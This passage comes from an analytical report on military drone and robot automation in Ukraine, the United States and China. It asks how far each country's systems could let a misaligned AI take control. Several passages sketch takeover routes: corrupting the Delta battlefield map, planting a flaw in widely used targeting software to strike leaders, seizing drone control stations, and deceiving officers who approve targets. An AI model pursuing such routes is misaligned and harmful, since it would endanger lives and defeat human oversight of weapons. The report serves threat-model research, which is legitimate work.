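National totals show no obvious jump in effectiveness either. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, Fedorov counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, or about one for every five drones made. This isn't a hit rate, because some drones only scout and others drop bombs and return. TechRadar reports that by about mid-July 2026 he was claiming more than 800,000 verified targets for that year. That is about 1.8 times the monthly pace of 2025, and the ministry planned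 to increase production by almost the same factor. If production kept to the plan, most of the extra hits could have come from more drones.

### How many drones need no pilot

In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly 2 million made that year:

10,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5%.

This leaves out guidance modules that units bought and fitted themselves. The share is certainly higher now, though there is no good public figure for 2026. Axe (2026) says in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI targeting reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range "middle-strike" drones in 2026.

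The Hornet, a loitering munition made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, has a range of over 200 km. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who says that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and attack a target by itself, but the source doesn't say how often a person chose the target first.

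Guiding a drone and choosing its target are becoming harder to tell apart. The 13th Khartiia Brigade's Bumblebee drones can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). The chief executive of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of systems in combat are truly autonomous. Both can be true, because a drone that can fly without a pilot may still have one on most missions.

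Ukraine has made less progress with swarms, in which drones share information and divide up targets. CSIS found only small experiments. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported Valerii Zaluzhnyi's prediction that machines will take over at least part of people's role by 2027. It also said that AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks, but Axe reports that by the spring of 2026, mid-range strike drones with AI targeting were continually hitting Russian supply convoys.

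### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. This is the clearest case of an attack in which no person chose the particular target. A New York Times investigation called it the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous AI attack drone, according to *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

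Ukrainian officials found a small Nvidia computer in a Russian drone where they had expected an antenna. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russian operators had sent the drone towards an area, and its software looked for a type of object it had been programmed to recognize, probably propane tanks. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that the recognition software was unencrypted, so investigators could read it.

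The evidence comes from one side of the war, but the drone had no antenna, which is hard to explain if a pilot was steering it by radio. Under the US definition, it was an autonomous weapon because its operators specified only a class of target. Earlier ones may have gone unidentified, since a drone that explodes as intended leaves little to examine.

The attack also shows how little equipment autonomy requires. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but resellers do. One such drone is far from an autonomous force, but *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) calls a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within the next few years.

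### Jamming and fibre-optic cable

Jamming is the main reason both armies want drones that can fly without a pilot. OSW cites estimates that it stopped up to 75% of all drones in 2024. Terminal guidance solves this when the pilot can see the target before the drone enters the jammer's range. If a stronger jammer cuts the link before the pilot sees a target, the drone has to find one itself or fail. Better jamming therefore gives both armies more reason to let software choose targets.

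A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem. The drone unwinds it from a spool, and the pilot gets a clear picture with almost no delay, even when the drone flies into a building. Drones with a cable are more expensive and less agile, and they carry a smaller explosive charge. Army Technology reports that they may miss as much as 80% of the time.

Estimates of how many drones use a cable differ. Euromaidan Press put the share in late 2025 at about 15% for Ukraine and 30 to 50% for some Russian units. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a weaker source, gives 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia. By either estimate, most Ukrainian drones still use radio, so the pressure to automate them remains.

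Control cables let human pilots keep flying drones, but they might not stop an AI from taking the drones over. An intruder can't hijack a cable-controlled drone by radio. If it took over the control station, however, it would have a link that nobody could jam, and the video would be good enough for a large AI model on the ground to fly the drone.

### Who makes the drones

Ukraine's drone industry grew by adding people and workshops. OSW counts 41 new aircraft companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, nearly all of them founded because of drones. Volunteers also assembled drones in home workshops. By January 2026, more than 160 companies were making FPV drones (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026).

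Scattered workshops are hard to bomb, but their products vary. The Unmanned Systems Forces alone fly more than 250 models, with different parts and methods of assembly. This variety causes problems for Ukraine's army and would also cause them for an AI, which would have to subvert many designs or persuade many small firms to cooperate.

The workshops also depend on foreign factories, mostly Chinese ones. Euromaidan Press cites estimates from the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, of how much of each part domestic makers supply:

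| Part | Domestic share |
|---|---|
| Radio control systems | 70% |
| Analog video transmitters | 55% |
| Flight controllers | 25% |
| Electric motors | 14% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% |

Every drone needs motors, so if motor imports stopped and nobody replaced them, FPV output would eventually fall to about a seventh of its previous level. Domestic parts makers also need imported materials.

Rapid growth is therefore poor evidence that factories can run without people. In Cotra's terms, the industry hasn't reached adequacy, because its output would stop if everyone stopped working. Its doubling time also can't be compared directly with the yearly doubling in Binder's model, because Binder's robots would have to make the motors, the machines that wind the motors, and the power stations that run the machines. Ukraine doubled one product by buying more parts from economies already large enough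 to supply them.

### Could a software update remove the pilots?

Piloted and autonomous drones can have the same frame and motors, so one could argue that a single software update could give Ukraine millions of autonomous weapons, and that it is therefore a mistake to be reassured by the number of pilots its drones need now.

A plain FPV drone usually sends poor analog video to the pilot and has no computer that could recognize a truck. CSIS says adding guidance means fitting a small computing chip or replacing the analog camera with a digital one. Fitting one company's kit, ZIR, can take several weeks to a month because each new drone needs manual adjustments.

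But the missing hardware is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100, and it fits the most common FPV frames. Putting one on each of 7 million drones would cost

7 million × $50 to $100 = $350 million to $700 million,

or 3 to 6% of what the drones would cost at the 2024 average price. The army uses up its FPV drones so quickly that if every new one came with a module, most of the fleet could have one within months.

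The argument is much stronger for drones that already have a module. ZIR's software can pick out infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks from a kilometer away, and the company is working on missions in which the drone finds and attacks targets in a set zone without communication. Drones that can lock on to a target the pilot marks may need only new software to attack whatever matches a description. A model trained to find trucks would presumably also find those of the army that launched the drone.

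Getting the update onto the drones would be a separate problem. Drones packed in crates can't download updates, and each of the many makers' software would need its own version. Makers also encrypt their software to stop the enemy from copying it. A misaligned AI that helped write one company's code could avoid these obstacles, because crews would install its changes themselves, but it would reach only that company's products.

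The small computers also limit what the drones could do afterwards. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that machine learning is easiest to put on drones when it does specific, predictable tasks that need little processing power or memory. A drone with this software could chase a vehicle, but an AI would have to plan the campaign elsewhere. It would then have to either give each drone its area and type of target before launch or keep in contact by radio. If people jammed the radio, the AI couldn't call off an attack or respond when its opponents moved.

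Even if an update worked perfectly, someone would still have to bring each drone out, arm it and launch it. The Fourth Law plans to automate takeoff and landing, and describes sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench and launch themselves at incoming drones. Armed drones waiting for a signal would be far more useful to an AI than the same number in a warehouse.

### How the drones compare with each threshold

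Ukraine's drones don't matter much in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios, because a superintelligence would invent something better. They are more relevant to Shulman's scenario, in which an AI gains human allies and helps them fight. A government that cooperated with such an AI could have millions of drones within two or three years without any automated factories, as long as other countries kept selling it parts.

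Ukraine's drone industry still depends on assembly workers at home and motor manufacturers abroad, so an AI that needed to make drones without human workers would gain almost nothing from it.

The first threshold that Ukraine's drones could approach is partial control of a military. The most widely shared software today is Delta, which collects reports from drones and other sources and puts them on a map that almost every unit commander can see. CSIS says that the military increasingly requires new drones to connect to it. An AI that corrupted Delta could hide its own forces, show enemies that don't exist and send crews to the wrong places. It could not use Delta to fly their drones, and pilots might notice that a supposed Russian truck was Ukrainian, though they would be less likely to notice if they had stopped checking. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera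 that commanders under time pressure often do what the AI suggests.

A widely used guidance system would give an AI more direct control. Ukraine uses about 10,000 Hornet drones every three months, or about 110 a day, and one company wrote their targeting software. If two weeks' supply were in storage, a hidden flaw in that software could affect about 1,500 drones with a range of over 200 km. That is far too few to defeat an army, but perhaps enough to kill many of a government's leaders in one night if crews launched them without suspecting anything. If most of the 7 million drones Ukraine plans to make each year used modules from a few suppliers, the same flaw could affect a large part of the army's firepower.

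## The United States: Replicator, its successors and automated command

Ukraine built its drone force while fighting off an invasion. The United States set out to copy part of it in peacetime, with far more money. Its first attempt, Replicator, had a published goal and a deadline, so it is a fair test of how fast a rich military automates when its survival isn't at stake.

### Hundreds instead of thousands

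Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 as a Pentagon plan to field thousands of attritable (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that many cheap machines are harder to wipe out than a few expensive ones, and that an enemy may have to fire an interceptor that costs far more than the drone it hits.

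The Pentagon kept most of its choices for Replicator secret. It confirmed four flying systems, including the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, and reportedly also picked an underwater drone. It hired seven companies to write software for autonomy and command. It asked Congress to let it move $300 million to the program in 2023, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

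By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered hundreds of machines. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* quotes T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the program, as saying that thousands more were on contract and still being produced when he left that summer. The Pentagon would not confirm either number. If "hundreds" means 500, the program delivered about 21 machines a month. Observers thought Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 a month, though most of those were much smaller and simpler.

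The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Replicator had struggled because some of the chosen systems were unfinished designs and others were too expensive or too slow to make for the Pentagon to buy in quantity. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could direct many drones from different makers together.

A drone's cost depends partly on where it has to fly. An FPV drone with a range of 20 kilometers is useful in a Ukrainian trench, but it can't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. The Congressional Research Service lists range and bad weather in the Pacific among the doubts about the systems the Pentagon chose. A drone that can cross a strait that wide needs a bigger airframe, more fuel or batteries, and a link that reaches over the horizon, all of which raise its price.

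The software problem matters more for a takeover. Separate control systems hinder intruders as well as commanders, but they may hinder a very capable AI less than they hindered the Pentagon. If the AI broke into every control station, it could run a copy of itself at each one, and the copies could coordinate the attack.

Replicator also never had a permanent home or steady funding, and Congress complained about its stalled progress, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). Some members of Congress found it hard to learn what they were paying for.

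### The case for Replicator

The program's defenders say its main product was a faster way to buy weapons. From the start, officials described it as both a purchase of drones and a way to improve how the department scales up and fields new equipment. Sarah Pearson of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the program, called it a "prototype effort" that her unit was handing over to the military services.

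Replicator went from an announcement to hundreds of delivered machines in two years, which is quick by the Pentagon's usual standards. The military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House hearing in October 2023 that the acquisition system could not meet Replicator's timetable, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal rules.

But Hicks promised a number, and the word "prototype" became prominent only after the Pentagon missed that number. Replicator's defenders would have a stronger case if a successor had used its lessons to buy drones much faster. A successor now buys drones faster, but its managers give most of the credit to a June 2025 executive order and new money from Congress.

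### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and absorbed it into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). A separate task force took over Replicator's work on shooting down enemy drones. The major general who directs the DAWG says in written testimony, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), that the group's job is to match what commanders need with what engineers and factories can supply. He draws partly on the example of Rubicon, a Russian drone unit with its own procurement, training and tactics, and argues that the advantage comes as much from organizing people around the machines as from owning them.

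The DAWG leads work on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. A sister program, Drone Dominance, buys drones weighing less than 20 pounds. Its managers explained the program at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 5 March 2026 (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

The program holds four competitions, one every six months, and posts the quantities and prices in advance. For the first, 25 companies brought drones to Fort Benning in Georgia. About 100 service members flew them for two weeks on missions such as hitting a target 10 kilometers away, scored the results, and said whether they would take each drone to war. The winners were to share orders for 30,000 drones and deliver them over the next five months. The managers planned to buy another 50,000 or 60,000 after a second round in August, and the committee's chairman, Roger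 Wicker, expected 300,000 by 2027.

The first orders work out at 6,000 drones a month, nearly 300 times the rate assumed above for Replicator. Most of that jump comes from buying a simpler product. If the program's $1.1 billion pays for all 300,000, the average price is

$1.1 billion ÷ 300,000 ≈ $3,700.

Owen West, the program's senior adviser, said that the military had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone that its adversaries get for about $500. The new price would be about a tenth of that, still about seven times what the adversaries pay. Ukraine plans to make 300,000 drones about every 16 days.

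Parts are the main obstacle to going faster. The program has to remove Chinese components, and Chinese firms hold more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said that only one American company makes drone motors, in Laconia, New Hampshire. She added that Ukrainian makers revise their designs every two weeks, while the Pentagon considers six months fast. The program's managers hope to catch up partly by bringing Ukrainian companies to the United States, and two had qualified for the first orders.

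American forces were already using larger drones in combat. A few days before the hearing, they fired one-way attack drones for the first time, against Iran. The weapon, called LUCAS, is a reverse-engineered copy of Iran's Shahed-136. Senator Jack Reed said they had used hundreds, about as many drones as Replicator had delivered in two years.

The program plans for pilots to do less in each round. Travis Metz, the program manager, said the second competition would require features that let a drone fly without a pilot's constant attention, partly because of jamming. West wanted to add autonomy by the second or third round and have the drones ready for any battlefield by 2027.

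Reed asked how the Pentagon would prevent miscalculation while commanding so many autonomous systems. Metz, who had 28 seconds to answer, said that the topic needed far more time and that operators are "on the loop" 100 percent of the time. He may have meant only that somebody is always in charge. If he used the phrase in its official sense, the planners of the largest American purchase of small drones already assume that machines will choose what to attack.

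### A request for $54.6 billion

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for the DAWG in a budget document on research programs, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) confirms nearly all of the total. It lists $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and calls it a multi-year investment. The other billion is probably in the ordinary annual budget, because the House later included exactly that amount for the DAWG in a bill that covers only annual funding. The overview divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

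| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defense against enemy drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Logistics for autonomous systems | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software that lets systems work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Training, personnel and exercises | 4.3 | 8% |

Less than a third of the money would buy drones, boats and other machines. Another $4.3 billion would pay for training operators, planners and commanders, and for exercises and upkeep, so the Pentagon expects its autonomous force to need many more skilled people. The $4.5 billion for software may matter most for a takeover. It includes "intent-based tasking", in which a commander says what the force should achieve and software assigns tasks to the machines. This would provide the common control that Replicator lacked, but it would also give an intruder one system to capture instead of many.

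The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, such as uncrewed jets that fly with fighter pilots. Together with Drone Dominance, this comes to $74.2 billion, or 5% of a $1.45 trillion request.

### What Congress did with it

The $53.6 billion was part of $350 billion in one-time "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to pass in a separate reconciliation bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in each chamber, but Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) reported in August that several Republican lawmakers saw too little support to pass it. The three defense committees that had published bills by then had funded none of the $350 billion. Republicans were drafting a smaller bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mostly for the war with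 Iran and replacing munitions.

The committees did include some money for the DAWG in their annual appropriations bills. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) announced $1 billion for it. The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its version until 16 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its summary of that bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, spread across the services.

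The House offered about 2% of the request, and the Senate between 5 and 6%. Even so, the House figure is more than four times the DAWG's 2026 budget, and the Senate figure is 13 times that budget.

The senators objected to paying for drones with one-time funding, not to the drones themselves. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that manufacturers won't expand for a one-time payment. It also notes that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's money. At that pace, the Pentagon would have taken years to turn $54.6 billion into machines even if Congress had approved all of it.

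The Senate's defense policy bill would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star general, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* adds that this would be the first new combatant command since 2019, and that the bill would also require a review process for autonomous weapons and military AI.

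### Targeting and planning

The American military has probably automated command faster than any other function, because doing so requires no new vehicles. The best-documented system is Maven Smart System, software that gathers satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map and uses image recognition to mark possible targets.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). In exercises, about 20 people with the software were roughly as efficient as the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The corps was aiming for 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have

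20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds per decision.

That is enough time to notice that a supposed missile launcher is a school bus, if the picture is clear, but not to check where the picture came from. A person approves each target, but an AI that controlled the software would control nearly everything the person could look at before deciding.

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image recognition had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking the results. Central Command had also tried software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, and found that it often did worse than people. AI has improved so much since then that that finding is probably out of date.

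Public information about use at scale is poor. American and Israeli forces made thousands of strikes on Iran in the first days of the 2026 war, but the number of strikes doesn't show how many targets software proposed or how often officers rejected them. The rejection rate would be especially useful. If officers rejected one proposal in five, they would clearly be exercising judgment, but a rate of one in 10,000 could mean either that the software was excellent or that officers had stopped checking its proposals.

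The Pentagon wants far more computing for this work. Its 2027 request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, with regional computing centers next to the combatant commands and smaller ones in containers for units in the field. This was also one-time money, so the committees' refusal to fund the $350 billion affects it too. If the Pentagon builds these centers, its AI will depend less on private data centers and on links that an enemy could cut. But a misaligned AI that had subverted the military's systems could also run in these centers, where it would be well guarded.

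### Supply and repair

AI in American military logistics mostly produces forecasts and schedules. It can predict which part of an aircraft will fail or how much fuel a unit will use, and a planner decides what to do. Even this has spread slowly. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office found that the services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, although the Pentagon had been telling them to adopt it since the 2000s.

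The 2027 request was more ambitious. Its $13.5 billion for logistics would pay for leased sites, thousands of modular container platforms, and commercial transport to move them without military ships or aircraft. A separate $500 million covers AI projects, including ones for maintenance, manufacturing and intelligence reports.

Shipping drones in containers could make the armed forces' own drivers and loaders less important. It could also help an AI that had captured the ordering system, because a civilian trucking company would move a container of drones without knowing who had really ordered it. But people would still drive the trucks, and the unclassified descriptions don't include robots that repair other machines. The United States is therefore a long way from meeting Carl Shulman's test of an automated military, which includes tanks and planes that robots maintain.

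### The dispute with Anthropic

Whether people stay in command also depends on what the Pentagon and its AI suppliers agree to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it.

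Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

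The government's worry closely resembles one that Shulman and Tom Davidson have raised, that a supplier could keep hidden control over a military's AI. The worry is reasonable for any supplier, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. Removing one company doesn't address it, or the possibility that a model has goals its maker didn't notice. Removal also makes other suppliers less likely to ask for limits, because they have seen what can happen to a company that insists on them.

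The Pentagon's own directive requires appropriate human judgment but permits autonomous weapons. Congress has mainly imposed reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reason. The secretary must also report to them every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. These requirements would help Congress notice a shift towards autonomy, but they don't prevent one.

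### An understanding with China

A promise between rivals might do more, since each side automates partly out of fear that the other will. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

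Even if both presidents meant it, "involved" could cover a general who approves a campaign and leaves every attack to software, or an officer who has 72 seconds for each target. Neither country has offered a way to check the other's compliance, and inspectors would find it hard to tell from the outside whether a drone waits for permission, because the difference may be a line of code. The understanding might still slow automation if officers on each side use it to argue against removing people. It would give little protection against a misaligned AI that could persuade or deceive the people involved.

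### Scharre's decades

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, thinks removing people from combat decisions will take decades. The record since 2023 mostly supports him. The Pentagon missed its goal of fielding a few thousand machines, and Congress is offering a small fraction of what the Pentagon requested next. The Senate's bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, compared with $202.9 billion for pay and benefits for service members and their families.

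Spending is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, though. $3 billion would buy about 800,000 small drones at $3,700 each, and a company that has written software to select targets can copy it onto every drone with a suitable computer at almost no extra cost. For many years, an armored division will cost far more than a drone brigade, even if the drones do most of the killing, as they already do in Ukraine.

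People will lose some decisions sooner than others. Submarine and bomber crews may keep theirs for decades. Small attack drones could start to choose their own targets within a year or two if Drone Dominance keeps to its schedule, and software already does much of the work that comes before a targeting decision. Scharre could be right about the American military as a whole even if part of it is automated much sooner, and on Davidson's view, automating a part may be enough for a takeover.

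His forecast also seems to assume that armies will keep adopting technology at about their usual speed. An AGI could remove two causes of Replicator's delay by writing the missing command software and helping to design cheaper drones. The motor shortage would remain, as would resistance from senators and from officers who want to keep their authority, but a war in the Pacific might ease all three obstacles. If jamming cut the links to thousands of drones, commanders would have to choose between letting the drones pick targets and leaving them on the ground.

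## China's capacity to make drones and robots

Chinese factories supply many of the parts that the Pentagon is trying to keep out of its small drones. China also installs more industrial robots each year than all other countries combined. If a misaligned AI needs an industry that can run without people, China's factories may be more useful to it than any army's drones.

### Why factories may matter more than arsenals

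A captured stockpile of drones would soon run out. If an AI used drones as fast as Ukraine plans to make them in 2026, a million would last about seven weeks. An AI that ran the factories and their suppliers could keep making more.

Binder argues that a country with an automated economy could make more weapons of every type than its rivals. If its arms factories needed no workers and its army needed few soldiers, a small country could have more firepower than a far more populous one that still relied on people.

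Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on AI partnerships at Google Cloud and military hardware at Airbus, makes a similar argument about the near future in a piece for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. According to a summary on Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, he argues that if uncrewed systems do most of the fighting, military power becomes the ability to combine AI with robotics and mass-produce the result. He thinks China currently has most of that ability. He expects most military robots to scout, clear mines or carry supplies, but armed robots need the same batteries, sensors and actuators.

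Very small weapons would weaken this argument. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that eight billion mosquito-sized drones, about one for each person, would fit in five shipping containers. An AI that could make such drones would hardly depend on how much steel a country produced. But somebody would have to invent them first, as with Yudkowsky's molecular machines.

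### What China makes

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to the latest count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents robot makers and published the figures in September (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026). The United States installed about 38,500 and Germany, Europe's largest market, fewer than 25,000 (Xinhua's Chinese-language service). Installations in the European Union fell by 11% (Popa, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, 2026).

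These figures count robots by where they were installed, and some were made elsewhere. Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, about a third of the 603,000 installed worldwide. The 195,000 excludes Chinese exports and the robots that foreign companies build in China. Chinese brands' share of their home market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). It fell to 55% in 2025 because foreign suppliers grew faster.

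China's lead in humanoids is much larger, though the market is tiny. The research firm Omdia estimates that the six largest makers, all Chinese, accounted for 87% of the roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, and that the American companies Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla together accounted for about 4% (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) bases its 95% figure on IDC data. Gasgoo gives China only 77.9% from the same data, apparently because it counts robots sold in China, while the 95% figure counts robots made by Chinese companies. If so, about one humanoid in six was made by a Chinese company and sold abroad. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the Chinese share even higher, at more than 97% for the first half of 2026.

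| Product | China | United States and Europe | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small non-military drones | Over 90% | Part of the remainder | Share of the world market, by maker |
| Industrial robots, 2025 | 354,000, of which 195,000 from Chinese brands | US about 38,500; Germany under 25,000 | Robots installed in the country's factories |
| Humanoids, 2025 | About 87% | About 4% from three US companies | Share of shipments, by maker |
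| Permanent magnets for drone motors and actuators | 90–98% | Part of the remainder | Share of world production |

Shipment numbers are weak evidence of what the robots can do. China Daily (2026) notes that Unitree, the second-largest maker, sells its humanoids widely for research, education and consumer use. Unitree is also a major maker of robot dogs. In its five-year plan, China expects companies to commercialize humanoids only towards 2030, according to the IFR.

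The magnets (share from Urbanski) may matter more than any of the finished machines, because nearly every drone and robot has electric motors, and the best small motors use magnets made with rare earth metals. China has tightened its export controls on these metals since 2025. More than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems depend on minerals that China controls.

China also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and many of the motors in Ukraine's drones. But Japanese companies have long led in the most precise kinds of reducers, though Chinese makers are catching up.

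### How much of this is an army

China's factories could equip a very large robot army, but China may not have one. Its military publishes no inventory of its drones or ground robots, so outsiders have to infer what it has from exercises, parades and occasional contracts. During a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Urbanski says China is training robots for combat in dedicated centers. But the Chinese military hasn't fought a war since 1979, and a robot that performs well on camera may do much worse in mud and under jamming, as Ukraine's ground robots often have.

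China's official position on human control places few limits on autonomous weapons. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but described them as weapons that can learn by themselves and that nobody can stop once they have started. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would probably fall outside that description. In November 2025, China abstained on a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that 156 countries supported and the United States voted against. China later said that it and the United States should keep AI under human control, but didn't define control.

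Converting China's civilian drone factories to military production would probably take months. Ukraine's drone output grew fivefold in two years with mostly foreign motors, and Chinese companies already make the motors. Those companies would still need explosives, fuses and jam-resistant radios, and China's army would need people to fly the drones unless software flew them. Larger machines would take longer, as Tesla's slow start with humanoid robots suggests.

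Some robots would need no conversion, because a robot that can unload washing machines from a truck can also unload artillery shells. An AI would need a great many robots for this kind of work, and no treaty on autonomous weapons would cover them.

### Whether authoritarian states could build faster

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (January 2026), Tom Davidson and MacAskill discussed why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

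MacAskill had explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours the year before. The number of factories grows fastest when a country uses their output to build more factories, but people usually want to consume some of it. A dictator can overrule them. MacAskill gave Stalin as an example, and his interviewer said the Soviet Union reinvested at about three times the rate of a rich country today. A dictator can also abolish environmental rules overnight, without the negotiation a democracy would need.

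Binder's model gives an idea of how much the first advantage is worth. A fully automated economy that reinvested everything would double about every 12 months, and one that reinvested half would double about every 20. If they started at the same size, then after five years the first would be larger by a factor of

2^(60 ÷ 12) ÷ 2^(60 ÷ 20) = 32 ÷ 8 = 4.

Four is a generous estimate, because people would still need to eat and so no ruler could reinvest everything. But China would start ahead, because it has kept a large manufacturing sector while Britain and the United States have moved further into services, which an industrial explosion needs much less than manufacturing.

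People in democracies are already resisting automation. According to Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, striking American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that competition would reward the countries with the fewest scruples and push the others to relax theirs.

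Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. This is presumably because economies have doubled about every 30 years, so a country one doubling ahead has the technology its rival would reach 30 years later. That makes sense if the country got ahead by developing better technology, but less so if it simply built more of the same factories. For example, the American economy is several times the size of Germany's, but German machine tools are not decades behind American ones.

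The case for an authoritarian advantage has other weak points. Binder expects companies and countries that own the machines to reinvest most of their output anyway, to keep up with each other. A robot company's shareholders might save as much as a dictator would, if voters let them keep the profits. RAND describes a view that early leads in AGI tend to fade because rivals can invest and imitate. An industrial lead might fade for the same reasons.

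Democracies also have size on their side when they cooperate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson models growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

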